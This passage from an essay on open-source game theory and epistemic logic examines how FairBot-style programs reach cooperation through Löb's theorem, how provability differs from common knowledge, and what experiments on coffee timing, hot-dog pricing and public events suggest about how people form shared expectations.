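- *a* ↔ (*r* and □*b*)
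- *b* ↔ □*a*

The programs then behave as follows.

1. *a* → *r*. A cooperates only if it received the code.
2. □*a* → □*r*, by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. There is no proof of *r*, so there is no proof of *a*.
4. B defects.
5. There is no proof of *b* either, if PA is sound, so A defects too.

Both get 1 even if the code arrived. The only change is that B can't prove it arrived. For the handshake to work, the programs must exchange code successfully, and each must be able to take that exchange as given when it reasons about the other.

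B's programmer could respond by letting B assume that the code arrived. B then looks for a proof of *r* → *a* instead of *a*, so *b* ↔ □(*r* → *a*).

1. □*b* → (*r* → *a*), by A's rule.
2. □□*b* → □(*r* → *a*), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □*b* → *b*, from line 2, internal necessitation and B's new rule.
4. *b*, by Löb's theorem.
5. *r* → *a*, because A can find the proof of *b* if it has B's code.

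If the code arrived, both cooperate and get 2. If it didn't, B cooperates with a defector and gets 0. If the code arrives with probability *p*, B gets 2*p* on average, compared with 1 if its programmer had submitted DefectBot, so the assumption gives a better average result whenever *p* is above 1/2. With *p* = 0.9, B gets 1.8. B doesn't know that its code arrived, and the programs don't have common knowledge of it. But B acts as if it knew, and A can determine this from B's code. This is a small formal version of the leap of faith that Benson-Tilsen thought people make.

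An acknowledgement would make things worse. Suppose A sends one when it receives the code, and B assumes *r* only if the acknowledgement arrives. Then A can't prove that the acknowledgement arrived, so it can't prove that B will cooperate, and it defects. If A waits for a further confirmation, B again can't prove that its message arrived, which is the problem Gray's generals face.

So the program game avoids the coordinated attack problem by guaranteeing delivery. Halpern and Moses cite Clark and Marshall's distinction between two sources of common knowledge. People can share it because they belong to the same community, as all licensed drivers know what a red light means, or because they were present together at some event. For computers, the first source corresponds to information that someone puts into them before they join the network. The handshake starts from this kind of common knowledge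 of the two programs' code and derives common knowledge of what they will do.

That is still a real step. The encyclopedia's article on common knowledge discusses Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each would go to the second floor, say, if they expected the other to go there, which depends on what the other expects, and so on. They can have common knowledge of the store, their wishes and each other's good sense and still not know where to go. Two FairBots also depend on each other, since each will cooperate if the other provably will. But common knowledge of their rules is enough to settle the outcome, because their programmers singled out one action to take on finding a proof.

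### Where proof and knowledge differ

All of this treats proof as a kind of knowledge, but the two follow different laws. Proof is the clearer idea because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on provability logic, provability in a fixed theory, unlike knowledge, has a single, unproblematic meaning.

Whatever someone knows is true. The corresponding law for provability would be □*x* → *x*, which PA proves only when it proves *x*. Adding the law for every *x* while keeping necessitation leads to a contradiction. Richard Montague proved this for knowledge in 1963. Let *n* be the sentence "nobody knows *n*".

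1. If somebody knows *n*, then *n* is true, so nobody knows *n*. Therefore nobody knows *n*.
2. That is what *n* asserts, so we have proved *n*.
3. By necessitation, somebody knows *n*, which contradicts line 1.

In this respect □ is more like belief than knowledge, and "common provability" is closer to common belief. The difference also affects the fixed-point definition. If knowledge must be true, ⊥ is also a solution for *c*, because nobody can know a contradiction and so both sides of the equation are false. Logicians therefore have to add that common knowledge is the weakest solution, the one that every other solution implies. This problem doesn't arise for □, because to show that ⊥ is a solution, PA would have to prove that it doesn't prove ⊥, and so prove its own consistency. Gorbow found the same pattern in his theory, where the uniqueness result holds for belief but fails once he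 adds the requirement of truth.

Aumann's definition of common knowledge assumes that people who don't know something know that they don't. Provability in PA lacks this property because PA, if consistent, never proves that a sentence has no proof. As a result, FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove that it does. If knowing something means being able to prove it in PA, neither program knows how its own match ends. The same is true when FairBot plays the default cooperator. Mutual cooperation between FairBots is common knowledge because a proof triggers it, but actions that programs take because a proof search failed generally aren't.

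The children's knowledge changes when their father speaks, and Halpern and Moses require an agent's knowledge to depend on what it started with and what it has observed since. But the theorems of PA never change, so provability in PA can't represent the moment when something becomes common knowledge.

PA proves every consequence of its axioms, however long the proof. A real program can only consider proofs up to some length, say *k* characters, so only finitely many levels of the hierarchy can hold for it. Each level is a different sentence and needs its own proof, and there are only finitely many texts of up to *k* characters.

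For example, suppose the proof of *e* takes 1,000 characters, the limit is a million, and each new level doubles the length of the proof. The tenth proof takes 512,000 characters and the eleventh would take 1,024,000, so the programs have mutual knowledge at level 10 but not at level 11. Like the generals, they reach only a finite level of mutual knowledge.

The fixed-point version can still hold under the limit, because *c* is a single sentence. Let *c* now be "there is a proof of up to *k* characters of both *e* and *c*". Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length applies to this sentence as it does to FairBot, and shows that *c* is true when *k* is large enough. So with a limit, the two definitions give different results, since *c* is true but most of the levels are false. This fits Barwise's view that they are different notions, though he wasn't discussing limited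 proofs.

### Common knowledge by construction

Like programs that prove theorems, agents in the standard models of economists and logicians get common knowledge suspiciously easily. In these models, an agent knows whatever is true in every state that the agent considers possible. If something is true in every state of the model, then everyone knows it in every state. Everyone therefore also knows that everyone knows it, and so on for every further level. The doctoral dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* examines how this affects arguments about the generals.

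Its target is a textbook model by Fagin and colleagues, which assumes that in every state one general attacks if and only if the other does, and each attacks only if he believes that he is attacking. Suppose both generals, Row and Column, attack. Row believes that he is attacking, and since the attacks coincide in every state, he believes that both are. So does Column. Because this reasoning holds in every state where both attack, common belief that both are attacking follows. The model therefore seems to imply that coordination requires common belief.

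*Uncommon Knowledge* replies that the model contains common belief from the beginning, because whatever holds in every state is automatically a common belief. The result still follows from the weaker assumption that each general attacks only if he believes the other will, as long as this rule holds in every state. But if the generals only believe to some finite level that they both follow the rule, they can both attack without common belief. In one of the dissertation's examples, they both attack with mutual belief at level 3 that they are doing so, but not at level 4. The dissertation summarizes this as "it takes common belief to make common belief". It compares the textbook result to a theorem of classical mechanics that treats planets as points, since the success of such models doesn't show that planets have no size.

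In the handshake too, the common knowledge about the agents' rules comes from the person who built the model. Once PA can prove each program's rule from the code, necessitation makes that rule available at every level. The comparison isn't exact, because the textbook model assumes that the generals' actions match, whereas the rules *a* ↔ □*b* and *b* ↔ □*a* don't, and PA has to prove that both programs cooperate.

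It is also unclear whether cooperation requires the higher levels of knowledge. *Uncommon Knowledge* imagines an angel visiting each general separately and telling him, truthfully, that the other will attack. Neither learns anything about what the other knows, and each might even think the other has gone mad and will charge without thinking. Both still have good reason to attack, because each cares only whether the other will. Similarly, FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and it doesn't separately check what the opponent has proved. When the opponent is another FairBot, that program must have found a proof too. But FairBot uses the same kind of evidence when it cooperates with CooperateBot, which never looks for a proof.

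## How people come to act on common knowledge

Two FairBots have common knowledge of their cooperation because they share a theory and each is certain to receive the other's source code. People have no such theory or source code, and they can't inspect each other's reasoning. They also lose track of "she knows that he knows" after a few repetitions, yet they still coordinate to meet for lunch or carry a sofa downstairs.

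In the December 2025 discussion, someone asked Benson-Tilsen what the human equivalent of FairBot is. He didn't think people are "actually computing anything really Lobian", but he vaguely thought that a leap of faith plays the same role, where at some point people just assume that there is common knowledge, or act as though there were.

If someone cooperates because she expects the others to, and they cooperate because they expect the same of her, the result is mutual cooperation, as it is between two FairBots. But she may not have reached her decision by anything like a proof, so evidence that people cooperate because of such expectations need not be evidence that they reason as FairBots do.

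### Flattening the levels

Benson-Tilsen's answer linked to *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (tsvibt, 2025), a blog post, apparently his own, about how groups agree on moral and legal lines. The post argues that coordination requires some approximation of common knowledge. Suppose Alice breaks a norm and you want to punish her. You need to know that the others also saw a breach, or they may think you are the one in the wrong. You also want to know that they know you knew this, so that they don't think you acted without being sure of their support.

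Working through such levels one at a time would be too slow for ordinary life. The post suggests that people *flatten* them by approximating the higher levels very roughly, storing the result, and keeping only what they need to track a few important points. After a public announcement, for example, people say "we've established that X". They then treat being established as a plain fact about X and stop thinking about who knows what about whom.

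Another shortcut is what the post calls "gemini modeling". I assume that you are basically me, with a few corrections (you haven't read something I read in private, for example), rather than imagining you as a separate person. This resembles Hofstadter's superrationality, in which players rely on the similarity of their minds. It also makes the higher levels very easy to work out, since a copy of me who heard the announcement will think of me as a copy too.

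The post's most elaborate example is authority. An officer can give orders because everyone knows that the others will punish disobedience, and that anyone who refuses to help punish it will be punished too. People perceive this as a single property of the officer, and they can easily reason further about it. For example, if I walk into a room and you notice my insignia, I may see that you noticed and that you didn't catch me looking. This adds only a couple of levels of knowledge about what others know to the many that authority already involves.

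tsvibt offers examples of flattening but no measurements. A forum post written in two hours, *Unrolling social metacognition*, has a similar idea. It holds that social learning compresses the higher levels into smaller units of working memory, so that people react emotionally to things six or more levels deep.

Flattening represents common knowledge compactly, while a leap of faith means assuming common knowledge that may not exist. Flattening would make such leaps easy and hard to notice, because someone who has stored only "we've established that X" no longer has the details that would show whether everyone knows that everyone knows X.

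### Critch's group of friends

Critch reports that after his 2019 paper a couple of dozen people asked him whether Löb's theorem describes how people naturally cooperate, and his answer is "probably sometimes". He calls cooperation *functionally Löbian* when people notice that they expect each other to cooperate and this expectation makes them cooperate. It is also *procedurally Löbian* if their mental steps resemble the theorem's proof.

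Critch's example of the procedural kind is a group of friends who might do something together. Here *x* is the feeling "we're all going to do the cooperative thing", and □*x* means "*x* checks out", which is to say that the person has examined the feeling and it seems right. In the steps below, *s* is the self-referring feeling that Critch writes as Ψ.

1. *s* ↔ (□*s* → *x*). As the group starts to seem wholesome, he has a tentative feeling *s*: "if this feeling checks out, we're all going to do the cooperative thing". He is sure that this is what the feeling says, but not that it is true.
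2. □*s* → □*x*. There isn't much to *s* apart from the expectation of cooperation, so if *s* checks out, *x* does too.
3. □*x* → *x*. If it checks out that the group will cooperate, he will feel part of a team and want to do his share. He thinks the others work the same way.
4. □*s* → *x*, from lines 2 and 3. This is just what *s* says, so *s* now feels true.
5. □*s*. The feeling checks out.
6. *x*, from lines 4 and 5. They are going to cooperate.

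The example follows the structure of Löb's proof closely, but its line 2 has much weaker support than the corresponding line in the proof. Deriving that line in PA requires necessitation, distribution and internal necessitation, while the example relies on an impression that the feeling has little content. There is also a risk that someone who knows the proof well will find its steps in his own mind when he looks for them.

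Critch describes his view as a mixture of mathematics, reflection and speculation, with no systematic psychological studies behind it. He guesses that about 40 per cent of his own intuitive processing of group cooperation is functionally Löbian and about 10 per cent procedurally so, and he doesn't know the figures for other people. He also warns that Löb's theorem is not a theorem about people, so its assumptions can roughly hold in a real group without the conclusion following.

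Löb's theorem can't apply to shared expectations, as the example of a bank run shows. If the depositors all expect a run, they all withdraw their money and cause one. If they all expect no run, they leave their money in the bank and there is no run. Let *x* be "there is a run" and *y* be "there is no run", and read □ as "everyone expects". Then □*x* → *x* and □*y* → *y* are both true, and everyone can know that they are. If Löb's theorem applied to expectations, the depositors would have to expect both a run and no run. This problem doesn't arise for provability in a consistent theory, because such a theory never proves both implications.

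Something other than Löb's theorem must therefore determine which expectation people form. FairBot's programmer settles it by making cooperation the action that needs a proof. In his example, Critch settles it by wondering whether the group will do something together rather than whether everyone will go home.

He also lists examples of cooperation that isn't Löbian. Someone who feeds a hungry neighbour and expects nothing back is not relying on the neighbour's cooperation. Neither is a farm inspector who picks up her cranky partner every morning because it is her job. A tit-for-tat player responds to the other player's last move, not to the move they expect now. Some cases are unclear. If Bob seems 5/10 nice, Critch might be 6/10 nice to him, after which Bob rises to 7/10, and so on up to 10/10. Each of them could be copying the other's past behaviour, anticipating more niceness, or both.

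### The loudspeaker and the messenger

In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) tested how people behave when they know different amounts about each other. They ran four experiments with 1,033 participants, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one game, the participant could work with a butcher to make hot dogs, which was profitable when the price was right but risky because the butcher might not take part.

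The experimenters varied how the partners learned the day's price. With private knowledge, each learned it separately. With shared knowledge, a messenger told both, and the participant also knew something about what the butcher knew. With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports these results:

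| What the partners had | Participants who tried to coordinate |
|---|---|
| Private knowledge | about 10% |
| Shared knowledge (two kinds) | just under half |
| Common knowledge | about 90% |

Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a category of its own, which lets them take the risk. This fits flattening well, since someone who hears a loudspeaker can just register that the price is public. It fits a general leap of faith less well, since participants who got the messenger's news would have had to make that leap, and more than half didn't.

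The handshake has a similar pattern, because two FairBots cooperate only when each can take the exchange of code as given. But almost any theory would predict more cooperation after a public announcement. The loudspeaker may work simply by making each partner more confident that the other will join. Suppose a participant earns 1 by working alone, 2 if both partners join, and 0 by joining alone. Joining is then worthwhile when the partner is more than 50 per cent likely to join. An announcement that raises this chance from 40 to 90 per cent would change the participant's choice, whether or not they have a concept of common knowledge. This explanation would be consistent with *Uncommon Knowledge*, which argues against the importance of common knowledge in explaining social behaviour.

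### Coffee before nine

In another experiment, people treated a few levels of knowledge as common knowledge much more readily. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet (2020), in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge*, tested whether people notice the difference. In their game, the Canteen Dilemma, two colleagues arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each knows only their own arrival time and chooses between the canteen and the office. The best result is for both to have coffee in the canteen, which requires that both arrived before 9:00. The result is slightly worse if both go to their offices, and the penalty is heavy if they split up.

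Players also stated how certain they were that the other player would make the same choice, and this affected their penalties. A player who claimed the highest certainty lost 1 cent if both went to the canteen, 2 cents if both went to their offices, and $9.21 if they made different choices.

By Aumann's definition, it is never common knowledge that both arrived in time, even when you arrive at 8:10 and there seems to be plenty of time for coffee. Your colleague may have arrived at 8:20, and would then think you may have arrived at 8:30. At 8:30 you would think your colleague may have arrived at 8:40, and two more steps lead to 9:00, which is too late. The argument about the two generals also applies. If the plan is to go to the canteen after arriving at 8:10, a colleague who arrives at 8:20 has to go too, and so on until someone has to go at 9:00. The only plan that always takes both to the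 same place is for both always to go to the office. Over ten rounds it would leave each player with $9.80 of an initial $10.

Bolander and colleagues ran the game for up to ten rounds with 680 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They also ran it for up to 30 rounds, without real money, with two classes, of 80 and 42 students, at the Technical University of Denmark. The results were similar in all three experiments. Participants went to the canteen about nine times in ten when they arrived at 8:40, and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. Almost half of the pairs with someone arriving at 8:50 made different choices. Of the 340 online pairs, only 46 finished ten rounds with any bonus left, and the average bonus paid was $2.36.

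Experience didn't teach the participants the safe plan. When the experimenters asked afterwards what time the colleagues could have agreed on as safe for going to the canteen, about three quarters chose a time between 8:30 and 8:50. Fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there is no such time. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Bolander and colleagues note that some participants may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense, but the other answers suggest that they misunderstood more than the term.

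These participants acted as though they had common knowledge. It is less clear that they were making a leap of faith, since they were highly confident at early arrival times and apparently saw no gap between what they knew and common knowledge. Bolander and colleagues call this an illusion of common knowledge. Flattening could explain it, if participants stored only the conclusion "we both have time". But they kept some of the detail, because their certainty fell slowly as the arrival time moved from 8:10 to 8:50.

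Going to the canteen was often sensible for an individual. Suppose someone arrives at 8:40, and their colleague is equally likely to have arrived at 8:30 or 8:50. If people go to the canteen nine times in ten at 8:30 and half the time at 8:50, the colleague will be there 70 per cent of the time, so going to the office alone would be a mistake. For someone who arrives at 8:50, the colleague arrived at either 8:40 or 9:00 and will be in the canteen about 45 per cent of the time. Those odds are close to even, and participants who arrived at 8:50 split about evenly between the canteen and the office. Both players would have kept far more money if both had always gone to the office, but neither could make that plan work alone.

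The participants' confidence was partly correct because others had it too, which is what Critch means by functionally Löbian cooperation. The experiment doesn't show that they reasoned procedurally. Their failure to follow a chain of five steps doesn't rule it out either, because the number of steps in Critch's example doesn't grow with the number of levels of knowledge.

### What people infer from a public event

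In the experiments with hot dogs and coffee, we have to guess people's beliefs about each other from their choices. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) point out in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* that a public event might trigger coordination directly, as when corals release their eggs and sperm at the full moon without thinking about what other corals know. They therefore asked participants what the characters in a story believe about each other's beliefs.

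For their first study they recruited 69 people and excluded nine who failed comprehension checks. Each participant read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes outside the garden where Edward is watering the plants. In the public version, Sally is there talking to him. In the asymmetrical version, her roommate tells her about the crash and that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then tells Edward about that conversation, so each knows that the other knows.

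Participants rated how certain they were that Edward had beliefs ranging from the simple "a car crash just happened" to ones with two, four and six embedded levels. In the public versions, the average ratings were 87.7 per cent for the simple belief and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 per cent for the deeper ones. Ratings of deeper beliefs were much lower when the information didn't support them.

The public ratings fall once and then almost level off, which is easier to explain by flattening than by reasoning through the levels. If every two levels reduced confidence by the same proportion as the first two, the rating for six levels would be about 57 per cent rather than the actual 72.5. The comparison is rough because the ratings may not behave like probabilities.

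The study also included a sentence with 18 levels, which began "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realizes that I understand" and was too long to follow. Participants chose which of three commentators they agreed with, rather than rating the sentence directly. One commentator thought that Edward and Sally have the knowledge no matter how many levels someone adds, one thought they don't, and one didn't know. After a public event, 63.3 per cent agreed with the first commentator, compared with 23.3 per cent in the asymmetrical version.

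In the second study, De Freitas and colleagues replaced the stories with cartoons, in case people had struggled with the sentences rather than the mental states. They recruited 59 people and excluded two. In the cartoons, two security guards see a student spill coffee in a library. The guards either stand in full view of each other or watch from between the bookshelves, and in one version each later learns from camera footage that the other saw them watching. The difference was larger than in the first study. When the guards were in full view, 89.5 per cent of participants accepted the 18-level belief, compared with 17.5 per cent when neither guard could see the other.

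Participants can't have reached these judgements by working through 18 levels. This is the best evidence here for something like flattening, though De Freitas and colleagues describe it differently. They propose that people sense that an event is public, or "out there", and infer that any number of levels would be justified. They also suggest a finite thought that refers to itself, namely that both characters know the event happened and both know that this whole thought is true. This is the fixed-point definition in everyday language. The thought is circular, like the sentence in Löb's proof, but people get it by watching an event and don't have to derive anything from its circularity.

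Participants in the study also made small leaps when neither guard could see the other, giving deeper beliefs average ratings of 30 to 36 per cent although nothing supported those beliefs. Two of the researchers made a similar mistake when designing the experiment. They assumed that asymmetrical information justified two levels of belief, until the third researcher noticed the error. The samples were small and individual answers varied a lot. The statistical model explained only about 30 per cent of the differences between ratings across participants. Nobody in either study had to act on a belief or lost anything by being wrong.

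### How to test for a Löbian pattern

None of these experiments used a Prisoner's Dilemma. In the games with hot dogs and coffee, a player who is sure that the other will join in does best by joining in too, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma a player who is sure that the other will cooperate does better by defecting. FairBots can cooperate there only because they can read each other's code. The participants couldn't read each other's decision rules, so the experiments can show how people act when common knowledge is missing, but not whether people could cooperate the way FairBots do.

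The experiments also don't separate the effect of expecting cooperation from the effect of the public event that produces the expectation. To test for functionally Löbian cooperation, researchers would have to change only how much cooperation people expect from each other and see whether the expectation then comes true. To test for the procedural kind, they could tell a group, "if we all came to expect this, we would all do it", without giving any other reason to expect it. If people reason as Critch describes, that announcement should sometimes be enough to make them cooperate. The researchers would also need a second group that hears the same statement about everyone going home, which would be equally true.

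tsvibt thinks that making an idea even slightly more complicated makes it much harder to turn into common knowledge, because it is harder to tell when others will think it applies, and harder still to tell when they will think that you think it applies. He is not sure this is true and would like to see a mathematical model. The experiments so far have used a price, a car crash, a spilled coffee and the time of day, all easy to recognise. To test the flattening hypothesis, researchers could announce a rule with several exceptions over the loudspeaker and see whether nine in ten people still coordinate.
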